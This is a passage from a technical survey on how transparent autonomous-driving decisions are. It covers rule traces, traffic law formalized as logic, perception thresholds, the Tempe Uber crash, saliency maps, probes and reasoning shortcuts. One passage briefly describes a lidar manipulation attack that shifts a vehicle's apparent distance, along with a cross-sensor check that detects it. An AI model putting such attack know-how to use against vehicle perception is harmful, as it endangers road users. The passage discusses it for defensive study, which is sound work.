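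The developers tested SIL over 2,100 metres on traffic from HighD, a set of highway recordings. It completed every run without a collision in one direction and 98% of runs in the other. On recordings from a US highway, it completed 96% without a collision. Three neural networks that learned from recorded driving collided much more often. The developers acknowledge that differences in how the systems controlled speed may have given SIL an advantage.

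The rules depend on accurate labels. When the developers reversed 5% of the labels, the rule for when moving right is the better option recognised only 38% of the scenes it should have. No independent expert checked the ten rules. The developers conclude that SIL "significantly enhances policy transparency", but their experiments measured collisions, distance, speed and lane changes. They did not ask anyone to read the rules and predict what the car would do.

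### Traffic law written as logic

Engineers can derive rules from traffic law instead of learning them from labelled scenes. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll did this for German highway rules in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), using temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always hold or must eventually happen.

The translation can change the law. *ROMAN* (2026) contains a formula that earlier researchers wrote by hand for a Chinese rule. The law permits drivers to turn right on red if they don't get in the way of other vehicles or pedestrians. In words, the formula is:

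- **If** the light or arrow is red, the car is turning right, no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, and a stop line or junction is near,
- **then** the car must exceed a certain speed within a certain time.

The formula requires something the law only permits, so a driver who waits for the green light obeys the law but violates the formula. The formula may be useful for testing whether a car gets stuck, but it doesn't express the same rule as the law. A reader would need to know both the law and the notation to notice the difference.

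Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center call this the congruence problem, meaning that a system's interpretation of a traffic rule has to match the legal one. Their paper is in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). In the same volume, Nguyen and colleagues observe that lawyers, who are best placed to find such mistakes, need a huge amount of time to understand logical formulas.

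Turning a traffic law into a rule can involve choosing numbers that the law does not contain. German law requires a "sufficient distance", and Manas and colleagues report that Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts to turn this into a number. McLachlan and colleagues allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5%, to match how police enforce them. Both choices are reasonable, but a trace that cites only the law would not show them.

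Manas and Paschke add exceptions to rules in layers, so that "do not cross a solid line" has an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle. The trace can then show both that the car crossed the line and that an exception allowed it. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) handles exceptions similarly in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process. If a car and an ambulance both drive through a red light, its rules classify the car's violation as punishable and the ambulance's as mitigated.

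*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty rules that German courts have produced about the solid white line alone. A driver must not cross the line to pass a car that is waiting to turn left, but may drive across a solid line that marks the edge of the carriageway. Properly stored cargo may stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. It therefore matters legally why the van at the start of this section has stopped, but the four rules do not use that fact.

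Zin and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 translate the twenty rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The best of three methods translated 15 correctly, and the others 12 and 11. One method turned an "or" into an "and" when describing which directions a lane was for. All three failed on the rule that drivers must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The translations also did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes precedence, the question that decided the case of the van.

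Using a language model this way is still much safer than having it write rules during a drive, because experts can correct the translation before any car uses it. Zin and colleagues also consider experts essential. They assessed whether the translations were correct but not whether other people could understand them.

### How much a person can follow

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Four rules form six pairs that could conflict, while AUTO-DISCERN's 35 rules form 595. Even 35 rules seems very few, given that one road marking needs twenty. Published examples may also make rule layers look simpler than they are in use. Censi and colleagues presented simplified rulebooks in their paper, but the rules in their production system cover many subtleties and odd cases in traffic law.

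The number of possible scenes grows even faster. In SIL, each of the eight sectors can be in four states, and the lanes to the left and right can each be valid or not, which makes 262,144 combinations even without counting distances. A person can follow the decision in any one of them but could never go through them all. A computer could easily do so and list, for example, every scene in which all the available actions are risky. People can therefore still inspect large rule sets, but mainly with software.

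Numerical thresholds make individual decisions harder to predict. With a 60-second limit, the car waits behind the van at 59 seconds and crosses the line at 61. A passenger who knows the rule but has not been counting would see the car suddenly pull out for no apparent reason.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people understand formal rules. Its 62 participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, along with rules for one team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether the rules allowed a losing plan or allowed no plan at all. On average they got 13.6 of 30 cases right, while random guessing would give about 10. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

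People who knew formal logic did better but tended to be overconfident. Participants were also too willing to approve rules, and usually misjudged those that allowed a losing plan. The same mistake would be worrying in anyone who has to approve a car. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) also examined misunderstandings of temporal logic among people with training in it, and warns that software will apply a rule even if people have misunderstood it.

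Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had to consider every plan that the rules allowed, which is harder than following the one line of reasoning in a single decision's trace. The experiment found no significant effect of complexity, although none of its formulas had more than 49 symbols. It provides strong evidence against assuming that people can judge a rule set just because they can read it, but little evidence about how well they can follow a single trace.

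Researchers have rarely checked whether people can understand rules written in temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as understandable to people, but none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

### The case for auditable traffic law

In TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* (2026), the Oxford computer scientist Ian Horrocks argues that companies can build cars that drive well, but their biggest problem is proving that the cars' decisions are safe and legal. He proposes adding a layer of explicit rules to check the car's behaviour, so that engineers and regulators can trace decisions to particular laws. Companies could also adapt a car to another country by changing its rules instead of retraining the system.

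Horrocks co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung-owned company that sells software for this kind of reasoning. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* (2026) reports that the company has teamed up with Ignite, a venture of the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella. They plan to sell carmakers a service that translates traffic laws into machine-readable rules and produces evidence for European type approval. Both companies would profit if regulators came to expect such evidence, and neither article reports a test of the product.

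The argument about different countries is convincing, since replacing a rule about turning right on red is much easier than retraining a network. According to Computer Weekly, the company's software records what the car does and compares it with traffic rules. This can reveal that a car broke the law, but not why a learned planner did so. The company's chief executive, Peter Crocker, also says that the software can show exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way, which would be true if the rules made the decision.

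Finding violations is useful in itself. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derived machine-readable requirements from traffic law and used them to monitor 20 automated driving systems in 15 scenarios. A monitor in the car's boot compared the paths of the car and the surrounding traffic with these requirements. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. The cars drove on real roads, but the surrounding traffic was virtual, so the monitor received the other road users' positions directly and did not have to recognise them.

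## What stays hidden in learned perception

In real traffic, a car has to get the positions of other road users from perception, and a rule trace goes back only as far as perception's output. Suppose a car stops at a crossing and the trace reads "stopped because pedestrian = true". A reader can follow the steps from that fact to the brakes. The fact itself comes from a score, say 0.83, which is the result of millions of multiplications on sensor data. Nobody wrote a rule for concluding "pedestrian", so the trace doesn't contain one.

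### How a score becomes a fact

Autoware's default threshold for lidar objects is 0.35, so a possible pedestrian with a score of 0.36 enters the scene description and one with 0.34 is left out. A rule that needs a yes or no then treats 0.36 the same as 0.99, and the trace reads "pedestrian = true" for both. The trace has no entry for the candidate at 0.34, so a reader can't tell a narrowly rejected pedestrian from an empty road.

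Even real pedestrians often get low scores. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, ran the image detector YOLOv8s on PIE and JAAD, two collections of video filmed from moving cars, with a threshold of only 0.001 to keep weak detections. It found 4,386 of 6,000 labelled pedestrians in PIE and 4,747 of 6,000 in JAAD. A third of the pedestrians it found scored below 0.284 in PIE and below 0.164 in JAAD. A threshold of 0.35 would have discarded all of these, on top of the 27% and 21% it had already missed. YOLOv8s is a general-purpose detector, and a carmaker's own would presumably do better. But every designer faces the same tradeoff, because a lower threshold keeps more weakly detected pedestrians and also more poles and trees mistaken for pedestrians.

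Some hybrid systems, such as DeepProbLog, avoid the threshold by passing the probability itself to the rules, so a 0.34 chance of a pedestrian could still make the car slow down. The rules calculate exactly from that probability, but the probability may be inaccurate. A score of 0.9 can be read as "right nine times out of ten" only if someone has checked such scores against the truth under similar conditions.

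### When a decision needs five facts

Most decisions depend on several facts. The trace for the broken-down van beside a solid line used five: how long the van had been stationary, the type of line, the clear distance in the oncoming lane, and the gap to the van on each of the two routes past it. If each fact is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five will be right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For all five to be right 99% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

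A false fact doesn't always lead to a bad decision. The car was still right to cross the line if the line was actually dashed, but wrong to cross it if a motorcycle was coming.

Real errors often share a cause. Both gaps depend on where perception places the van, so one wrong position can make two facts wrong. Fog or glare can affect more. All five facts would be right 95% of the time if they only ever failed together, and 75% of the time if no two ever did. Shared causes can therefore make a trace less likely to contain a false fact, but they also produce traces with several false facts at once.

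This matters most when one part of the system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the camera and the lidar each fail to recognise a pedestrian 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will fail once in 400 times. If the same unusual outline makes both fail, it could happen as often as once in 20. Repeated attempts by one sensor have the same problem. Five independent failures in a row would happen about once in 3.2 million times, but a person who is hard to recognise now will probably still be hard to recognise a tenth of a second later.

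### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to reconstruct those seconds.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other", and its assumptions about how the object would move depended on that class. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. To predict a path, it combined this assumption with the object's earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it left out the positions recorded before the change.

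| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
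| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. At 2.5 seconds, it reasoned validly that a bicycle in the left lane would continue along that lane and so would not get in the way. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

The car still didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The software didn't alert the operator when the second began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. By then hard braking could no longer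 prevent the crash, and the design did not allow it just to soften an impact. The software instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The readable logs were very useful to investigators. They showed that the sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, that the software had erased her history each time it changed her class, and that one second had passed without emergency braking. Investigators could connect each problem to a design choice, and Uber could change it. The later software kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering might have left nothing comparable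 to the table above.

The logs did not show why the classifier labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a vehicle again. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the system failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. This explains why the software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing there, but not why the classifier chose "vehicle". The final report treats the two problems separately. It notes that the software could identify pedestrians, and its only comment on the wrong classifications is that identifying objects is challenging for any such system.

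Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the company, this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the actual impact. This is good evidence that better software could have avoided the crash. But the new version included several changes, so the replay doesn't isolate the cause of the original misclassification.

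### Maps of the pixels that mattered

One of the most common tools for examining the network itself is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars*, Kim and Joe (2022) divided an image of 64 by 64 pixels into 64 squares, blacked out one square at a time, and measured how much the numbers in the network's last hidden layer changed. The larger the change, the more strongly they coloured the square. They give the example of a network that recognises a straight road by the blue sky above it, a mistake that a map highlighting the sky would reveal.

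A map that highlights the right object does not necessarily show what the network relied on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) warns that a map can sit neatly on an object even though the network relied on the surroundings, and that a faithful map can look misplaced because it shows this reliance. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) gives a clear example from a network that recognises hand signs. One method drew compact maps around the fingers, while another drew broad maps over the whole hand. When the researchers restricted the input to the region marked by the compact maps, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average. They concluded that the network used the whole hand and that the compact maps were less faithful. The exact figure deserves some caution because *SVD-Fusion CAM* cites a 2024 critique of this measure.

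*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews several other tests of faithfulness that don't depend on how a map looks. One is to scramble what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels a map marked as important, retrained the network and measured how much worse it performed. Several mapping methods did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels.

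In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels from an image, starting with those a saliency map ranks as most important, and record how quickly the model's score falls. A fast fall suggests that the map found the right pixels. The result depends on how many pixels they remove at a time and what they replace them with. Blacking out part of a street scene also creates an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone.

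Florez-Zela found another problem by running deletion tests on 300 pedestrians from each video collection. The test measures the area under the curve of falling scores, and a smaller area is supposed to mean a more faithful map. But the area also depends on the starting score. If two detections start at 0.8 and 0.2 and both scores fall steadily to zero, their average heights are 0.4 and 0.1, so the second map appears four times as good although both performed equally well. The correlation between the area and the starting score was 0.70 for PIE and 0.82 for JAAD. Anyone who compared the raw areas would have concluded that the weakest detections, which matter most for safety, had the best explanations.

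Florez-Zela used the same detector and mapping method on PIE and JAAD. Even among detections of similar strength, the saliency maps were less faithful on PIE in the middle range of scores. An engineer who has validated saliency maps on one set of roads therefore can't assume they will be equally faithful on another.

Even a faithful map would have given the Tempe investigators only part of their answer. It could have shown which sensor readings led to "vehicle", but those might have been the same readings that should have led to "pedestrian". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes tests for maps made for contrastive questions, such as "Why Car and not Truck?". The tests remove the highlighted regions and measure whether the network can still distinguish the two. The question "Why vehicle and not pedestrian?" is much closer to what the investigators needed to know, but the map would still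 show only a location in the image, and someone would have to guess what about that location mattered.

### Comparisons with learned examples

Prototype models offer more than a location. They compare parts of an image with examples learned in training and base the decision on the similarities. Such a model might classify an object as a vehicle because part of it resembles the rear wheel of a car in a training image. Knowing this would give an engineer a reason, for example, to add more pictures of people pushing bicycles.

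The resemblance can be misleading, though. *This looks like what?* (2025) notes that the network computes similarity from its internal numbers, and it is unclear whether a high value reflects colour, shape or something else. One remedy it suggests is to change a feature such as colour and check whether the prototype still responds. *Tell me why* (2025) tested prototype models on images of birds and found that a single prototype often matched different parts of the body. In one test, an average of 504 prototypes had some influence on the result. Most explanations show three or four, which often account for only a small fraction of the prediction.

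People may still like such explanations. In *PiPS* (2026), which applies prototypes to networks that label every pixel of an image, 26 people rated them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.15 for visual similarity and 3.60 for whether the feature was present in the image. These ratings measure plausibility, because participants could judge whether two image patches looked alike but not whether the network had used that similarity.

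### Concepts inside the network

A probe tests whether a network's internal numbers contain a particular concept. Researchers record the numbers for many images and train a simple classifier to predict the concept from them. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed six small models that answer questions about images. The researchers used a driving simulator to create sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian was walking.

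The probes detected pedestrians almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres but did worse at 30 to 50 metres. Most other concepts also became harder to detect with distance, so distance is a shared cause of errors. A pedestrian's walking direction was hard to detect at any distance, which is worrying because a car needs it to predict whether the pedestrian will step into the road. A model with extra training on driving had much the same weaknesses.

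Some models contained the right information but still gave the wrong answer. In images of a truck five metres away, a probe of InternVL3.5 identified almost perfectly which of the truck's indicators was on, but the model's own answers were little better than guesses. A probe can therefore show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it.

To test whether the model uses the concept, Theodoridis and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers in the direction the probe had learned and asked it to describe the image. In one case, the original description mentioned a person walking across a rural road. After the change, the model described the road, the cornfields and the barn, but no person. This is much stronger evidence of use than the probe's accuracy, because changing the concept changed the output. The method didn't work for walking direction. The pedestrian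 probes also classified between 82% and 98% of 168 real street images correctly, so they had not just learned quirks of the simulator.

These models answer questions about a scene but do not drive. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to examine what driving networks predict about surrounding vehicles. Investigators in Tempe could read the wrong prediction in the log, but a probe might be the only way to recover such a prediction from an end-to-end network.

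A probe finds only the concepts that someone thought to look for. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a driving model's internal numbers as a list of features, only some of which are active at once. They worked out what a feature meant by looking at the images that activated it most, and acknowledge that not every feature has a clear meaning. The model they examined scores each possible path separately for collisions, traffic lights and other things. Features for "car ahead" affected all the scores, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model had learned that a car close in front often means a junction or a light.

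Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features, which raised the model's overall driving score from 0.50 to 0.59, although the car made less progress. The original model without the autoencoder had scored 0.52. The features clearly affected the driving, but Motzkus and Bernhard chose them for their influence on the scores, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone understood what the features represented.

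### Checking one sensor against another

Another proposal is to use logic inside perception, before the facts reach the planner. A car normally combines the data from its sensors, a step called sensor fusion. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes building a scene graph from each sensor's data before fusion. A scene graph lists objects and the relations between them, such as "the van is in front of the truck". The software checks each graph against common sense and physics, then compares the graphs with each other.

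The check is designed to catch an attack that manipulates the lidar data so that a vehicle appears nearer or farther away but stays on the same line of sight from the camera. Lidar and camera still seem to agree because the vehicle occupies almost the same part of the image. By the paper's calculation, an attacker could move a vehicle by more than 40 metres this way. In the main example, a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the manipulation changed the relation between the van and the truck in the lidar graph. The camera graph still had the original relation, which exposed the contradiction.

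The contradiction is easy to understand, but it doesn't establish which sensor is wrong. The lidar relations come from geometric rules applied to detected objects, while the camera relations come from a large learned model prompted to "Build a scene graph from this image". If that model gets a relation wrong, the check raises an alarm about correct lidar data. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest that the comparison could also help identify what an attacker changed. That would explain a manipulation of the data, but not why a classifier working with genuine data mistook a pedestrian for a vehicle. The method detects some errors, but one detailed scene gives little evidence of how often it would miss an error or raise a false alarm.

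Agreement between sensors does not prove that they are right, because both may have made the same mistake or learned the same wrong concept. Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, points out that a checker that starts only when the network reports an object can catch false detections but not missed ones. Comparing sensors helps if at least one of them detected the missed object. Keser also finds that existing checks, including those across sensors, still need to be made explainable.

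A simple rule against sudden changes of class might have helped in Tempe. Cars don't turn into bicycles, so the rule could have raised an alarm about four seconds before the impact. The software still wouldn't have identified the object as a pedestrian, but it could have slowed the car until the class stopped changing. However, the class may also keep changing for harmless objects, and a car that slowed down each time would have the same problem with false alarms that led Uber to suppress braking.

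## How correct decisions can rest on wrongly learned concepts

In Tempe, the object's class kept changing, so the log at least showed that something was wrong. A network can also make the same mistake every time and still produce correct decisions, which is called a reasoning shortcut. Suppose it classifies every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops for pedestrians and red lights, so every decision in training is correct, but the rule trace for each pedestrian reads "stopped because red light = true".

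The risk depends on how the network learned its concepts. A detector like the lidar network in Autoware's default setup trains on objects that people have labelled, and those labels tie the word "pedestrian" to pedestrians. Hybrid systems that learn only from correct actions have no such labels.

### Training on actions alone

DeepProbLog and similar systems calculate the probability of an action y for an image x as a sum over all combinations of concepts c:

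p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c; K) × p(c | x)

The network gives p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts c, such as "red light but no pedestrian", given the image x. The rules K give p(y | c; K), which is 1 if the combination leads to the action y and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of stopping is therefore the total probability of all combinations that require a stop. Training adjusts the network to make the correct action as probable as possible.

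The earlier example used the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" and a network, here called network A, that gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. Suppose the image shows a red light on an empty road. Network B wrongly swaps the two probabilities, giving "red light" 0.2 and "pedestrian" 0.9.

| Combination | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 0.72 | 0.02 |
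| Pedestrian only | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **Probability of "stop"** | **0.92** | **0.92** |

Both networks get the same training score because the rule treats the two concepts identically, and nothing in the formula connects the name "red light" to red lights. If network B swaps the concepts in every image, training on more images won't correct it. In their overview of the problem, Marconato and colleagues prove that this holds even with unlimited data whenever different combinations of concepts lead to the same action. They also explain that developers can easily miss the problem because they expect names to mean what the programmer intended, as they do in an ordinary logic program.

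### Counting the possible mistakes

This rule is small enough that we can count every way a system could get the concepts wrong and still make only correct decisions. There are four possible scenes.

| On the road | Correct action | What the network can report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |
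| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |

The network has one option in the first scene and three in each of the others, which makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to match scenes with reports. All 27 always produce the correct action, but only one gives the right concepts for every scene, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts.

In 21 of the 27 cases, the network gives the same report for at least two different scenes that require a stop. For example, it might report "red light" for all three. Renaming the concepts afterwards couldn't repair such a network, because it doesn't distinguish those scenes. Exchanging the two names would fix only one of the 26 shortcuts, the one in which the network has swapped the two concepts.

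Labels reduce the number of ways the network can classify what is on the road and still make the right decisions. If people mark whether there is a red light in every training image, the network has to output "no red light" when there is only a pedestrian, so it must output "pedestrian" to make the car stop. When the light is red, the car stops either way, so the network can output "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", both when a pedestrian is there and when one isn't. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. If people label pedestrians too, only the correct one remains.

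Restricting what each part of the network can see also helps it learn the right concepts. Suppose one part sees only the traffic light and another sees only the road ahead. When the light is red and the road is empty, only the first part can make the car stop, so it has to detect red lights. When a pedestrian is the only reason to stop, the second part has to detect the pedestrian. This leaves only the correct solution, even without concept labels.

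This argument holds only if the training images include all those scenes. If every pedestrian in the training images crosses while the car's light is red, the perception network can always report "no pedestrian" and the car will still stop for the red light every time. With the same network, the car would later drive at a pedestrian who crosses while the car's light is green.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for the count. For each action, the formula raises the number of concept combinations that lead to it to its own power, then multiplies the results. The example gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27. For a driving dataset with 21 concepts and four actions, the formula gives a number with 904 digits. It assumes that the network can learn any match between scenes and reports, and that training covers every combination.

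### An ambulance with the same network

Marconato and colleagues concede that a system with a reasoning shortcut can still be useful. Its decisions can be as accurate as those of a system with correct concepts, and they still follow the rules. If the rules never change and the roads resemble the training images, the car may drive well. Problems arise when someone reads the explanation or uses the concepts for another purpose.

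The 2023 paper illustrates this with an autonomous ambulance. Its engineers reuse a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights, and they add a sensible rule that the ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian. The new rule lets the ambulance continue, so it drives at the pedestrian. The network made the same error before, but the old rule was to stop at red lights, so the vehicle still stopped for pedestrians.

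Reading the rules would not have prevented this. A proof that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is true would not have prevented it either, because the network doesn't set "pedestrian" to true when a pedestrian is in view.

In the original car, a passenger might have noticed the mistake if the display listed a red light as the reason when there was no traffic light. Named concepts make such mistakes easier to notice, but they help less when a pedestrian crosses at a red light. If the network reports only the red light, the explanation looks correct, and the passenger can't tell that the network has missed the pedestrian.

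### Do trained networks make these mistakes?

The count shows only which mistakes are possible. To find out how often networks make them, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered all 100 pairs of digits and included the correct sums, but did not label the individual digits.

Researchers tested three ways of using the rules: DeepProbLog, the semantic loss (a training penalty for breaking the rules) and logic tensor networks, which treat truth as a matter of degree. For each method, they collected 30 networks that were nearly perfect at the task. Between 83% and 100% of these networks had learned a reasoning shortcut, meaning they reached correct answers using wrongly learned concepts. When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

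They then used only 16 of the 100 pairs and never combined an even digit with an odd one. The networks still processed each digit separately, but this was no longer enough for them to learn the digits correctly. With the semantic loss, they got almost every sum right (a score of 99.3 out of 100) while misreading almost every digit (0.2).

The tasks are artificial, and the researchers chose the 16 pairs to make such mistakes possible. But real driving data also lacks many combinations. Few recordings will show a pedestrian, an ambulance and a broken traffic light at the same time.

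### Four actions and 21 reasons

The main test on real roads uses BDD-OIA, a dataset that Xu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). To get scenes where choosing an action is difficult, they selected 22,924 five-second clips, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Online workers marked which of four actions were possible (go forward, stop or slow down, go left, go right) and chose the reasons from a list of 21, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left".

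*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses the dataset. It takes the last frame of each clip, with 16,028 images for training, 2,259 for validation and 4,548 for testing.

Xu and colleagues' network predicts both actions and the reasons for them. Learning to predict the reasons made its actions more accurate, but no rule connects the reasons to the actions. Researchers who study reasoning shortcuts turned the 21 reasons into concepts and wrote rules that compute the actions from them. For example, the car may go left if there is a left-turn lane, a green left-turn light or a car ahead turning left, unless a missing lane, an obstacle or a solid line prevents it. Other rules prevent the car from stopping and going forward at the same time.

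Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this task with and without concept labels. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a network misses something or reports something that isn't there.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions, plus a push towards using all concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
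| Concept labels only, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Training with concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by 3, so an engineer who compared only the actions would choose the system with much worse concepts. Over ten training runs with correct actions only, the standard deviation was 0.1 for the action score and 6.2 for the concept score, which means that the networks drove almost equally well even though the quality of their concepts differed considerably.

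When the researchers examined which concept combinations the networks confused, they found that for some actions, the network trained on actions alone gave the same combination for every scene that required the action. In effect, it had learned one concept for each of these actions and split it across several concept names. A rule trace for such an action would therefore list the same facts in every scene that required it.

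A rival system scored well on both measures, with 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for concepts. It was a concept bottleneck with concept labels, but it also used extra unnamed concepts, which could carry other information into the decision (a form of leakage).

### Pedestrians without a label

Even with labels, the concept score stayed near 60, which may partly be due to how the labels were collected. Xu and colleagues asked workers for the reasons that justify an action, not for everything in view. If a car waits at a red light while people cross in front of it, a worker might mark only the red light. The dataset then has "pedestrian" marked as false, although several pedestrians are visible.

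Most images with pedestrians probably don't have a label giving a person as a reason for stopping. The average image in the dataset contains eight pedestrians, but the published table lists a person as a reason for stopping only 163 times. That figure may be wrong, because the same table lists 5,255 riders and only 233 cars, so some rows may have shifted. But even if the correct count is 5,255, that is less than a quarter of the clips.

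Many of these people are on the pavement, and leaving them out is reasonable if the label means "a person is in the way". Leaving out people who are crossing at a red light is a bigger problem, because a network trained on such labels could learn to report pedestrians only when the light isn't red. An ordinary car would still correctly stop for the red light, but the ambulance, which may ignore it, would need to detect those people.

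The labels also distort the score. A network that correctly detects a pedestrian at a red light loses points if the annotator marked only the light. A low concept score on BDD-OIA is therefore evidence that the network's concepts don't match the labels, but they may still match what is on the road.

Marconato and colleagues found a related problem with left turns. In many images, going left was possible but the concepts needed to justify it had negative labels. Their table lists 1,404 labels for the three concepts that permit going left and 12,264 for those that permit going right. Networks trained on these labels learned never to predict the concepts for going left, and training on more of the same labels would not fix that.

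Synthetic images avoid the problem of missing labels. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a collection of tests for reasoning shortcuts that includes BDD-OIA and a synthetic counterpart called SDD-OIA. Software generates the road scenes in SDD-OIA, so it can record the position of every pedestrian, including those who don't affect the decision. Developers can also deliberately generate scenes that differ from the training set. However, a network may recognise computer-generated pedestrians better than real ones.

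### Finding a shortcut

Developers can check for possible shortcuts before training. The countrss program in rsbench turns the rules and available labels into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the possible shortcuts, then estimates how many there are. It assumes that the network processes the concepts separately, because the calculation would otherwise be far too large. Marconato and colleagues describe another method, by Takemura and colleagues (2026), that uses answer set programming to check whether the rules allow only the intended concepts.

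After training, the best test is to compare the network's concepts with labelled images. This needs far fewer labels than training does, but it is only as accurate as the labels. A simpler measure, called concept collapse, is the share of concept combinations that the network never outputs. It detects a network that outputs "red light" for everything, but not one that has swapped red lights and pedestrians, because that network still outputs every combination.

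Without any labels, developers can look for wrongly learned concepts by training several networks and comparing them. If one network classifies a pedestrian as a red light and another doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. Even if they all agree, they may have learned the same mistake.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses this comparison to warn users about unreliable concepts. BEARS trains a group of networks to learn different concepts while still getting the actions right, then averages their concept predictions. Suppose one network classifies a pedestrian as a red light and another classifies it correctly. The average gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, so the user can see that neither label should be trusted. Both networks classify green lights correctly, so "green light" keeps a high probability.

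A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty. If it gave "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each and treated them as independent, the chance of neither would be 0.25, and the probability of stopping would fall to 0.75, which training would discourage. In BEARS, each network gives stopping a probability of 1, so the group does too, even though it can't determine whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian.

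BEARS doesn't remove shortcuts, but it helps engineers decide which concepts to label first. Marconato and colleagues report that this approach needs fewer labels than choosing them based on an ordinary network's uncertainty, and that an ensemble of five to ten networks is enough. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets a similar result with one network that predicts the concepts step by step, so its prediction for "pedestrian" can depend on its prediction for "red light".

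### What the remedies cost and guarantee

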